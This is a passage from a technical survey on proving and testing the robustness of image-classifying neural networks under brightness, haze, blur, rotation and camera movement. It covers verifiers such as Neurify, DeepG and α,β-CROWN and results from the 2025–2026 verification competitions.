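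If one setting in a million fails, a tester sampling at random needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) uses a more efficient method, multi-level splitting, which approaches rare failures in stages. Suppose 10% of settings have a margin below 5, and 10% of those have a margin below 4. At each stage, the program keeps the samples with the lowest margins, makes small random changes to them to produce new samples, and lowers the threshold. If six such stages bring the margin below zero, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and each stage may need only about a thousand samples.

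Webb and colleagues report that the method reproduced the results of formal verifiers on benchmark problems and worked on larger networks. Any failure it finds is a definite counterexample. If it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate, and the method could miss an isolated failure surrounded by settings with high margins. Engstrom and colleagues found many separate peaks for rotations and shifts, which suggests that this could happen with realistic image changes.

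*CC-Cert* (2021) bounds the probability that a semantic transformation with randomly chosen settings changes the classifier's answer, and certifies the picture if the bound is below a chosen limit. Its tests include some combinations of transformations, which enumeration handles badly.

Driving systems also use segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. Guarantees for separate pixels add up badly. If each of a million pixels has a one-in-100,000 chance of breaking its guarantee, the simplest bound on the chance that any of them does is 10, which is useless for a probability. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, instead make one statement about the whole output. They draw m altered images, give each a score for how far the network's output departs from a reference, and sort the scores.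 With confidence

1 − betacdf_(1−ε)(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ),

a new altered image has a probability of more than 1 − ε of scoring no higher than the ℓ-th smallest score. Here betacdf is the cumulative beta distribution, a standard function in statistics. If ℓ = m, so that the limit is the largest score seen, the confidence becomes 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. For 300 images and ε = 1% that is 95%, exactly as in the 3/n rule.

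Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on street scenes and medical images, and reported much less conservative bounds than earlier methods. They made each altered image by adding weighted noise images to the original, so the results don't apply to tilt or fog. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the weights.

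## Proofs for brightness, contrast, haze and blur

VeriVis proves a property by running the network on every picture a transformation can produce. A verifier calculates with a whole range of settings at once, so it can handle changes that produce too many pictures to run. This works well for brightness, contrast and uniform haze, because each pixel value changes in proportion to the setting.

### A failure between four tests

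Suppose that brightening a seed image by β, on the scale from 0 to 1, gives a classifier the margin

m(β) = 0.11 − ReLU(β − 0.20) + 2·ReLU(β − 0.32).

A tester who tries β = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gets margins of 0.11, 0.11, 0.01 and 0.07, which are all positive, so the classifier passes.

The graph of m consists of straight pieces. It bends only where the input of a ReLU crosses zero, at β = 0.20 and β = 0.32, so its lowest point must be at one of these breakpoints or at an end of the range. At β = 0.32 the margin is 0.11 − 0.12 = −0.01. The classifier fails between 0.31 and 0.33, and the four tests missed that band. (Sixty random settings between 0 and 0.4 would have had a 95% chance of hitting it, but checking the breakpoints finds a failing band of any width.)

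In a real network, the breakpoints of later layers depend on those of earlier layers, and there may be too many to list, so verifiers use bounds instead.

### Bounds and splits

The simplest kind of bound is an interval. For β between 0 and 0.4, the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.20 and the second between 0 and 0.08. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0.11 − 0.20 + 0 = −0.09, which is negative and so proves nothing. The margin never actually gets that low, because the first ReLU reaches 0.20 only at β = 0.4, where the second outputs 0.08. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same β.

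Splitting the range proves three quarters of it safe. Between 0 and 0.2 both ReLUs output zero, so the margin is 0.11, and between 0.2 and 0.3 the margin is at least 0.01. Between 0.3 and 0.4 the lower bound is still −0.09, so that quarter remains unproven.

A better method keeps each neuron's output as a formula in β. Between 0.3 and 0.4 the first ReLU outputs exactly β − 0.20. The input of the second runs from l = −0.02 to u = 0.08, so its bend lies inside the range, and the verifier replaces the bent graph with one straight line above it and one below. In the verifier Neurify, the lower line has the slope u/(u − l), here 0.8. The margin is then at least

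0.11 − (β − 0.20) + 2·0.8·(β − 0.32) = 0.6β − 0.202.

The lowest value of this bound is −0.022, at β = 0.3, which is much closer to the true minimum of −0.01. But the lines aren't better everywhere. At β = 0.3, the lower line allows the second ReLU to output −0.016, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes this drawback.

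Since the bound is negative, the verifier runs the network at the suspect setting, β = 0.3. The real margin there is 0.01, so the negative bound was a false alarm. The verifier then splits the problem at the bend of the second ReLU, into β ≤ 0.32 and β ≥ 0.32. Neither case contains a bend, so the bounds are now exact, and they reveal the failure at β = 0.32. In a larger network, Neurify repeats these steps, starting with the uncertain neurons that most influence the output.

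A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) explains that the running time of complete verifiers can grow exponentially, while incomplete verifiers leave more true properties unproved as networks get deeper and image changes get larger.

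### One input in place of thousands

A neuron in the first layer might have weights of 2, −1 and −0.5 on three pixels. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1, the neuron's sum can move by up to 0.35 in either direction. If all three must brighten or darken by the same amount, the weights partly cancel, and the sum can move by at most 0.05. A verifier that accounts for this starts with bounds seven times as tight.

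Mohapatra and colleagues encode this knowledge in an extra layer placed in front of the network. The layer takes the transformation's settings as input and outputs pixel values. The seed image is fixed, so its pixel values become constants in the layer. An existing verifier for norm-bounded changes can then check the enlarged network over an interval of settings instead of a ball of images.

The table gives the new value of a pixel x. C is the colour of the haze, and B is the value of the same pixel in a blurred copy of the picture.

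| Change | New pixel value | Change per unit of the setting | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness β | x + β | 1 | needed |
| Contrast α | x + (α − 1)x | x | needed |
| Uniform haze ε | x + ε(C − x) | C − x | not needed |
| Blend t with a blurred copy | x + t(B − x) | B − x | not needed |

Every entry in the third column is a known number, so the extra layer is linear. Brightness and contrast together need two inputs. Brightening a picture and then adding haze is harder, because the formula contains the product of β and ε, which a linear layer cannot compute.

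Some verifiers represent such a family of pictures directly. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses star sets. A star set contains every picture made by adding multiples of one or more generator pictures to an anchor picture, with linear limits on the multiples. For brightness without clipping, the seed image is the anchor and an all-white picture is the only generator.

Haze and blending never leave the valid pixel range, because the result always lies between two valid values. Brightness and contrast can leave it, so software clips the result z to between 0 and 1. Mohapatra and colleagues write this as

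min(max(z, 0), 1) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

For z = 1.2 the formula gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and for z = 0.7 it gives 0.7. Clipping therefore adds two ReLUs per pixel value, which the verifier handles like any others. If β runs from 0 to 0.2, only pixels above 0.8 can exceed 1, so clipping adds no uncertainty for the rest. A large bright sky can contain many pixels above 0.8 and add a lot of uncertainty, so the verifier may have to split the range of β more finely.

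### Neurify on a steering network

Three of the four researchers who built DeepXplore also worked on Neurify, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) presented in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. The team tested Neurify on a version of Nvidia's DAVE steering network with 10,276 ReLUs, while earlier verifiers had handled networks with about 300 neurons. The network's inputs were pictures from the Udacity data, each with 30,000 pixel values. Neurify could run for up to an hour on each property, and the table shows some of the results for ten random pictures.

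| Change | Range | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel independently | up to 1 grey level | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each pixel independently | up to 10 grey levels | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brightness | up to 10 grey levels | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | up to 70 grey levels | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Brightness | up to 100 grey levels | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast | 0.99 to 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
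| Contrast | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Contrast | 1 to 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

All ten pictures had a counterexample when each pixel could change independently by up to 10 grey levels, but Neurify proved all ten safe when every pixel had to change by the same amount. A study of only norm-bounded changes would have found no evidence that the network could handle slight changes in lighting.

"Safe" has a weak meaning here, though, because Wang and colleagues accepted any steering angle less than 30 degrees from the original. A car with axles 2.8 metres apart and its wheels turned 30 degrees drives in a circle with a radius of under 5 metres, so the proofs rule out only extreme errors. The large threshold also makes the counterexamples alarming. On seven of the ten pictures, some brightness change of up to 100 grey levels moved the steering by at least 30 degrees.

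For brightness alone, testing every level is a simple alternative to using a verifier. If the camera records whole grey levels, changing a picture's brightness by up to 100 levels in either direction gives only 201 versions. VeriVis ran about that many through the much larger classifier VGG-19 in five seconds. Neurify left two of the ten pictures undecided after an hour each, and testing every level would have settled both.

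Verifiers are more useful when settings change together. VeriVis tested contrast and brightness separately, and it would have to try 6.5 million combinations per picture to cover the same ranges together. Adding contrast to a verifier that already handles brightness means adding one more input.

### Colour and lightness

Mohapatra and colleagues built their extra layers into a toolkit called Semantify-NN. Besides brightness and contrast, it covers hue, saturation and lightness. Encoding these is less direct, because a pixel's red value rises, stays level and falls again as its hue moves around the colour wheel. Each of these segments is a straight line, so a few ReLUs reproduce them exactly.

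The experiments measured the largest change that could be proved harmless, averaged over 200 pictures. The table compares three proof methods against a grid search for failures. In the first method, the verifier uses only how much each pixel's value can change and treats the pixels as independent. Lightness and saturation run from 0 to 1, and hue from 0 to 6.

| Network and change | Independent pixels | Extra layer | Extra layer and splitting | Failure found by grid |
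|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 neurons: lightness | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 neurons: hue | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Traffic signs, 4 layers of 256 neurons: lightness | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Traffic signs, 4 layers of 256 neurons: saturation | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, the extra layer and splitting together made the provable lightness change more than 200 times larger. The average true limit lies between the last two columns, so it is known fairly precisely for lightness and saturation. For hue on the CIFAR-10 network, the last third of the range between no change and the failures found by the grid is still unsettled.

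The bounds seem to apply to one randomly chosen wrong class per picture, which is easier to rule out than all of them. The CIFAR-10 networks were also only 60 to 70% accurate on unaltered pictures.

Mohapatra and colleagues limited the contrast change to 1, 3 or 5% and measured how large a brightness change they could then prove safe. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) covers contrast changes of up to 10% but brightness changes of only up to 1%, combined with a slight rotation, on 100 handwritten digits. Splitting the rotation range into smaller pieces raised the share of digits proved safe, and reusing intermediate results between pieces made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast.

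### Haze, and why fog is harder

*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) expresses haze as constraints for the verifier Marabou. The constraints describe the network, replace every pixel x with (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the haze colour and ε is between 0 and p, and require a wrong class to score at least as high as the right one. If no solution exists, the classifier labels the image correctly at every haze level up to p. The DeepCert tool searches for the largest such p.

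The proofs covered only small ReLU networks, with 30 pictures from each of two datasets. On speed-limit signs, testing and proofs gave the same haze limit for each of the 30 pictures. On CIFAR-10, they disagreed about one picture. Testing put its first failure at ε = 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.0723. The classifier was wrong at 0.0723, 0.10 and 0.15, right at 0.18 and 0.20, and wrong again at 0.365.

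The test missed the earlier failures because it used a binary search. It tried 0.5, where the classifier failed, then 0.25, where it passed, and from then on looked only above 0.25. This works if a classifier that fails in light haze also fails in all denser haze, which was not true of this picture. With proofs the same search is legitimate, because a proof for all haze up to 0.25 includes every lighter haze. (The network classified only about half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so erratic behaviour is not surprising.)

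The proofs also confirm that a classifier's resistance to norm-bounded changes poorly predicts its resistance to haze. On one traffic sign, two classifiers had the same norm limit of 0.002, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. On another sign, the classifier with the lower norm limit withstood more haze.

DeepCert tests contrast and blur but proves nothing about them. A verifier could also handle contrast, with clipping added. The contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), divides by the setting ε, so a linear layer can't represent it directly. Substituting a = 1/(1 − ε) turns it into a(x − 0.5) + 0.5, which is linear in a.

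Uniform haze gives every pixel the same share of the haze colour, as if the whole scene were at one distance. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze needs more complex models. In the standard physical formula, a pixel showing an object at distance d becomes

e^(−kd)·x + (1 − e^(−kd))·C,

where k is the density of the fog. If half the light from an object 50 metres away gets through, then so does 87% from 10 metres and 25% from 100 metres. The car ahead stays visible while the junction behind it disappears. A proof for uniform haze up to ε = 0.75 does not cover this picture, because no single value of ε produces it.

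Fog of this kind still has only one parameter, k, if the distances are known. But each pixel's value now follows a curve that depends on its distance, so the verifier has to enclose each curve between straight lines and split the range of k until the lines are tight enough. The problem again has thousands of parameters if the distances are unknown and each pixel's can vary freely, or if the fog is patchy.

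### Blur

Applying one fixed blur filter to a picture is a linear operation, but varying the blur's strength makes the proof harder. DeepCert takes its filter weights from a bell curve that widens as ε grows, and the weights are not linear in ε. VeriVis avoids this problem by using filters with whole-number widths. Pei and colleagues note that the number of possible widths is at most the picture's shorter side in pixels, so a program can try them all. This does not cover blur widths between whole numbers, such as those between 3 and 4 pixels.

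Brückner and Lomuscio's parameterised blur kernels (2025) give the blur filter a continuous strength setting, so a verifier can cover a range of strengths. The simplest such filter mixes the sharp picture with a blurred copy, as in the last row of the earlier table. At strength t, a pixel of 0.2 whose neighbourhood averages 0.6 becomes 0.2 + 0.4t. This is as easy to verify as haze, but it may not match the blur a camera produces. Halfway through the range, the picture has crisp edges surrounded by a halo, whereas a lens slightly out of focus softens the edges themselves.

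*veriFIRE* (2026) describes a wildfire-detection project in which the manufacturer's blur model contained nonlinear operations that current verifiers don't support. The developers therefore trained a second network to approximate the blur model and placed it in front of the detector. The second network's four inputs are two offsets in position, the width of the blur and the intensity of the target. The developers consider its error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Strictly, however, a proof about the combined network applies only to the approximated blur. Extending it to the manufacturer's model would require a proven limit on the difference between the two blur models at every setting, which good average accuracy doesn't provide.

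### Verifiers in 2026

Since 2020 an annual competition has compared verifiers on standard problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are still too loose. It supports many kinds of network, including transformers. Two researchers had the AI system Claude Code write the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months.

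The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values, so its inclusion in the competition does not show that verifiers can prove such a network safe over any useful range of brightness. The problems closest in form to a brightness proof use networks that generate road images and then assess them. These networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

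Results for smaller networks better show what verifiers can prove. With up to 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures against independent pixel changes of up to 2/255. Another 658 cases ran out of time. The network, which came from a benchmark of networks trained to make proofs easier, was 83.5% accurate on unaltered pictures. Architecture matters as well as size. The α,β-CROWN team shrank vision transformers to about 70,000 parameters to make them manageable.

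Most of this progress concerns norm-bounded changes. Verification has largely focused on these, as Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. A brightness or haze layer lets the same programs check a semantic transformation, but the competition scores do not show how wide a range of brightness or haze the programs could verify on a modern driving network.

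Verifiers can have bugs, so a reported proof may be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one, but nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance. A false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. To catch more false proofs, one benchmark includes planted counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can also produce a false proof. Neurify rounds its bounds outwards to prevent this.

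In some current tools, "verification" also covers weaker results. NNV3 offers sound analysis and a mode that runs the network on samples and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Tumlin and colleagues recommend the sampling mode when exact analysis is infeasible. Another entrant in the competition, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its search finds no violation, and its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

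## Proofs for rotation, scaling and camera movement

Brightness and haze change each pixel in place, but a rotation moves the whole picture across the pixel grid. Every new pixel is therefore a mixture of old ones, and the mixture changes with the sine and cosine of the angle. A single pixel's value can rise, bend sharply and fall again within a few degrees. A verifier designed for straight-line changes needs additional methods to handle such curves.

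### One pixel under a small rotation

Take a black picture with a long white horizontal line, one pixel high, in the row just above the centre. To fill a pixel of the rotated picture, software looks up the point in the original that the rotation carries there. This point usually falls between four pixels, and bilinear interpolation mixes their values, giving the nearer ones more weight. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from the left column to the right one, and a fraction b of the way from the lower row to the upper one, the new value is

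(1 − a)(1 − b)·P + a(1 − b)·Q + (1 − a)b·R + ab·S,

where P and Q are the lower left and right pixels, and R and S the upper ones.

Pixel A lies 10 places to the right of the centre. If the picture turns clockwise by an angle q, A takes its value from a point 10·sin q rows above the centre row. Left and right neighbours are equal here, so only the height matters. A's brightness is 10·sin q until the point reaches the white line at 5.74 degrees, where A is fully white. After that, its brightness is 2 − 10·sin q, which falls to 0.61 at 8 degrees.

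Pixel B lies 20 places to the right and changes twice as fast. It is white at 2.87 degrees, black again at 5.74 degrees, and stays black up to 8 degrees.

The sine is almost straight over such small angles, so most of the difficulty comes from the kinks. A kink can occur whenever the point crosses into a new cell of the grid. A pixel 100 places from the centre crosses about 1.7 rows per degree, so its curve in a real photograph can have dozens of kinks over a 30-degree range.

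### Intervals that admit impossible pictures

As the rotation goes from 0 to 8 degrees, A and B each take every value from 0 to 1. A verifier that stores only these two intervals must allow for a picture in which both are white. No rotation produces that picture, because the tilted line crosses the centre row in one place. When A is white, B is black, and when B is white, A is a middle grey.

Suppose a classifier's margin on this picture is 1.6 − A − B. The sum A + B is never more than 1.5, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the classifier is correct at every angle. But the intervals allow a sum of 2, which would make the margin −0.4, so the proof fails.

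Splitting the range into eight one-degree pieces fixes this. Between 2 and 3 degrees, A is at most 0.52 and B is at most 1, which leaves a margin of at least 0.07. Seven of the eight pieces pass. The piece from 3 to 4 degrees fails, with a lower bound of −0.05, but both of its halves pass, so the proof uses nine pieces in total.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues used this approach in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), the paper that introduced the verifier DeepPoly. They enclosed the rotated picture in pixel intervals, divided the range of angles into small pieces and checked each piece. Any verifier for norm-bounded changes can accept such intervals, but the method can require many pieces. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a pixel at the edge moves almost two rows per degree. Keeping that movement below a tenth of a pixel within each piece takes about 600 pieces for a range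 of 30 degrees, and adding a scaling or a shift multiplies that number.

### Lines fitted to samples

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) kept the link between pixels and angle in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their system, DeepG, encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines, both written as functions of the angle. The verifier can then use the fact that A and B depend on the same q.

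The program finds a line by sampling. Suppose it computes B at 0, 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8 degrees. The line on or above all six values with the smallest average gap is 1.473 − 0.184q, where q is in degrees. This line is not yet a valid upper bound, because the peak at 2.87 degrees lies between two samples and is 0.055 above the line.

A proof has to find the worst such violation, including any that the samples missed. It can do so because a pixel's curve has a known speed limit. The point that supplies B's value moves at most 0.349 rows per degree, and the brightness changes by at most 1 per row, so B changes by at most 0.349 per degree. The line changes by 0.184 per degree. The violation (B minus the line) therefore changes by at most L = 0.533 per degree. If it is J₁ at one end of an interval of width w and J₂ at the other, then nowhere in between can it exceed

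(J₁ + J₂)/2 + L·w/2.

For the interval from 1.6 to 3.2 degrees, this gives 0.117. The program halves the intervals and computes more values of B until no interval could contain a violation more than, say, 0.01 above the largest one found. It then raises the line by that largest violation plus 0.01, which gives a proved upper bound of about 1.538 − 0.184q.

The proof also uses sampling, but only to choose where to put the line. A poor choice makes the bound loose, but the bound still holds. The same Lipschitz argument is hard to apply to a whole network because nobody knows a good L for it, but here it concerns one pixel, and L can be calculated from the geometry.

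The same procedure gives an upper line for A of about 0.011 + 0.174q. Adding the two lines shows that A + B is at most 1.55 anywhere between 0 and 8 degrees, which leaves a margin of at least 0.05. This proof takes a single pass, while the proof with intervals needed nine pieces.

One line still fits a tent-shaped curve badly, so Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used several in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation and Lipschitz Optimisation*. At each point, the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines, and the lower bound is the highest of the lower lines. With two upper lines per pixel, the upper bound on A + B drops to almost exactly the true maximum of 1.5. Over the whole range, the average gap between A's bounds is 1 with an interval, about 0.4 with single lines and about 0.28 with two upper lines. The gap can't shrink to zero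 without splitting the range. The highest of several lines can't rise and then fall, so the lower bound can't follow A up to its peak and back down.

Durand and colleagues rewrote this algorithm and compared the two versions on plain rotations. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the time fell from 910 to 99 seconds for a range of 5 degrees and from 891 to 531 seconds for 20 degrees. The area between the bounds shrank by only 1% and 7%, respectively. These times cover computing the pixel bounds, not verifying the network.

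If the software rounded positions to the nearest pixel, VeriVis could cover the smaller range with a few hundred runs of the network, judging by how the number of runs it needs grows with picture size. Much of the work in these proofs is needed because they allow interpolation.

### Large networks and training

On large networks, passing bounds through every layer becomes slow or gives uninformative bounds. GeoRobust, which Wang, Xu and colleagues presented in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023), treats the network as a black box. As Durand and colleagues explain, it applies the Lipschitz search to the network's output rather than to pixel values. The program runs the network on images transformed by chosen combinations of angle, scale and shift, and concentrates on regions where the margin could still fall below the lowest value found.

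This removes the limit on network size, but L is a problem again because a program with access only to outputs can't derive it from the weights. A guarantee based on an assumed L holds if no slope between the tests is steeper than L. Engstrom and colleagues found many small, separate peaks in the error under rotations and shifts, so this assumption needs support. Without a proved L, the method is better described as a systematic search for the worst setting.

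Another option is to train networks that are easier to verify, as Yang, Laurel and colleagues did for geometric changes in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2023). Such training has to compute bounds for every picture in every round, so it is practical only if the bounds are fast to compute. Durand and colleagues' camera bounds take 42 seconds per digit, so one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training digits would take 29 days. Durand and colleagues list the work by Yang's group with methods that reduce a rotation to a form that norm-bounded verifiers can process. Those methods give looser bounds but compute them much faster, and training can adapt the network to this looseness.

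Training a network to make proofs easier usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand independent pixel changes of up to 8/255. It is 57.2% accurate on unaltered pictures, and a verifier could prove 35.5% of the pictures safe. These figures are for norm-bounded changes and may not apply to rotation.

### Moving the camera

Rotating a finished photograph is a crude model of a badly mounted camera. If a camera turns to the side, one edge of a traffic sign grows and the other shrinks. When the scene is flat, as a sign or a road marking is, a formula called a homography gives the new picture exactly. A pixel at (u, v) takes its value from a point whose horizontal position has the form

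(h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉),

with a similar fraction for the vertical position. The nine numbers depend on how the camera moved. The denominator produces the perspective, and for rotation, scaling, shear and shifts of a flat picture it is simply 1.

For a camera turning sideways by an angle ψ (yaw), the formula of Durand and colleagues can be rewritten as

u₀ = x_c + f·tan(α + ψ), where tan α = (u − x_c)/f.

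Here x_c is the centre column and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100 and a turn of 5 degrees, the centre pixel takes its value from 8.7 columns away, a pixel 50 columns to its right from 11.4 columns away, and a pixel 50 columns to its left from 10.5 columns away. With a plain shift, the distance would be the same for all three.

When the denominator reaches zero, the point goes to infinity and no speed limit exists. Durand and colleagues calculate that this happens only at angles of 72 degrees or more, far outside the ranges they study. They could therefore derive L for each camera movement, fit lines to samples and shift them as before. They also adapted VENUS, a complete verifier, to accept lines instead of pixel intervals.

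The method assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing passes in front of the flat object. If the camera only rotates, the formula holds for scenes of any shape. But rotation brings new scenery into view at the edge of the frame, which the program has to fill in. On CIFAR-10, with a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, 34% of pictures were provably safe when the border was filled with black and 42% when it mirrored the picture.

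Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 pictures per dataset. The table shows the share of pictures they proved safe for each movement.

| Camera movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (turning up or down) | 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
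| Forwards | 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertically | 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

They say the figures for roll and sideways movement are high because these amount to plain rotation and shear, which training often includes. That can't be the whole explanation, because by their own formulas vertical movement is plain scaling, yet it does much worse on CIFAR-10.

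The distance that pixels move may matter more. The limit of 72 degrees implies a focal length of about 43 pixels for a digit 28 pixels wide. At that focal length, a yaw of 5 degrees moves the whole digit by nearly 4 pixels. A roll of 5 degrees is a less severe change, because it leaves the centre in place and moves the corners by less than 2 pixels.

The proofs were slow on a laptop. For CIFAR-10, computing the pixel bounds took 31 minutes on average, and checking the network took 41 seconds. For traffic signs, checking the network was the slower step, at 89 minutes.

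The last experiment used a classifier that helps pilots by detecting whether the runway is visible. Only 16% of the pictures were provably safe when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and 1% when it turned by up to 1 degree. Durand and colleagues present this as a practical vulnerability, but loose bounds or ordinary misclassifications may account for much of the 84% that were not provably safe under movement. From 500 metres away, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 centimetres shifts the runway by a fifth of a pixel, and it would be surprising if a classifier failed on most pictures after so small a shift.

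### What general verifiers solve

The annual competition tests verifiers on problems that have already been translated into their standard format. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 main and 9 additional benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A year later, Ladner and colleagues counted 24 main and 6 additional benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

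Four of the main benchmarks in 2026 start from a meaningful change to a picture:

- **MetaRoom** moves or turns a camera in an indoor scene. The best tools settled 99 of 100 problems.
- **Distribution shift** shears handwritten digits by means of a network that learned what sheared digits look like. Six tools settled all 72 problems.
- **LinearizeNN** varies the sideways position and heading of a taxiing aircraft. Nine tools settled all 60 problems.
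- **cGAN** varies the distance to a car ahead. The best tools settled 20 of 21 problems.

MetaRoom's success rate is less impressive given how small its ranges are. The benchmark's examples are a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees, far less than the vibration of any vehicle. It also gives the verifier a separate interval for each pixel, so the set being checked includes images that no camera position produces. The other three benchmarks put an image-generating network in front of the network under test. The verifier then works with a few inputs or a learned code for the change, but the result applies only to images the generator can produce.

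Several tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. This is sensible because running a network takes little compute, and a single failure shows that the property doesn't hold. NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of samples. If none fails, it computes a loose enclosure of the possible outputs, then a tighter one, and where possible an exact one. Kaulen and colleagues describe the same sequence for the 2025 version.

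SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, runs a standard gradient search and then attempts one proof by linear bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On these benchmarks, finding failures is much easier than proving that there are none. This may not hold for rotation, since Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient search misses most of the failures that a grid of angles and shifts finds.

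Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted input range, to allow for rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just beyond the limit, and both results would be correct. Since 2026, counterexamples must satisfy the limits exactly.

### Between certified and attacked accuracy

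The next table compares proofs with searches. "Not refuted" is the share of problems for which no tool found a counterexample, which corresponds to attacked accuracy. The times are averages for the first three rows and the average time limit for the others. A dash marks a figure missing from the published results tables.

| Pictures and change | Network parameters | Proved | Not refuted | Time per problem |
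|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, yaw 0 to 5° | – | 25% | – | 50 s |
| CIFAR-10, yaw 0 to 5° | – | 7% | – | 32 min |
| Traffic signs, six camera movements | – | 0% | – | 94 min |
| MetaRoom, tiny camera movements | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93% | 94% | 3.5 min |
| MNIST, learned shear | 0.3 to 0.9 million | 89% | 89% | 5 min |
| LinearizeNN, position and heading | 0.2 million | 98% | 98% | 15 min |
| cGAN, distance to a car | 0.5 to 68 million | 38% | 43% | 17 min |

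A picture in the gap between the two figures either has a failure that the search missed or has a true property that the proof method could not prove. The classifier with the margin 1.6 − A − B was an example of the second case, since there was no failure for a search to find, but intervals over the whole range could not prove this.

On MNIST, the share of images that Durand and colleagues proved safe falls from 76% for a yaw of up to 1 degree to 25% for up to 5 degrees and 0% for up to 10. Loose bounds probably explain part of the decline, because each pixel's curve has more kinks over a wider range. Real failures probably explain some of it too, since a yaw of 10 degrees would shift a digit by about 7.6 pixels, more than a quarter of the picture's width. Running each network on a grid of a hundred yaw angles would have taken seconds and given an upper bound on the share that is safe, which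 is missing.

VENUS is a complete verifier, but only for the set of pictures between the fitted lines, which still includes some that no camera movement produces. A picture from this set that fools the network therefore may not show a real failure. To check, the tester can make the true picture at the corresponding camera angle and run the network on it. If the network fails, the failure is real. Otherwise, the tester can split the range at that angle and try again.

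The same caution applies to MetaRoom, because its counterexamples are pictures inside the pixel intervals that the permitted camera movements may not produce. The 94% is therefore an upper bound only for the intervals, and the network could be correct under every permitted camera movement in all 100 problems.

A plausible reason for the zeros on traffic signs is that the networks really are weak, though 178 of the 600 attempts ran out of time. The competition also has a traffic-sign benchmark, in which each pixel can change independently. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the benchmark's 45 problems, and no tool proved any of the 45.

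Time limits can even reverse a comparison between networks. Ladner and colleagues report results for a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network on which α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% of pictures safe against pixel changes of up to 2/255. For the wider version, the figure is only 60.3%. But the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of pictures for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one, so either could be more robust.

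## Certificates from randomised smoothing

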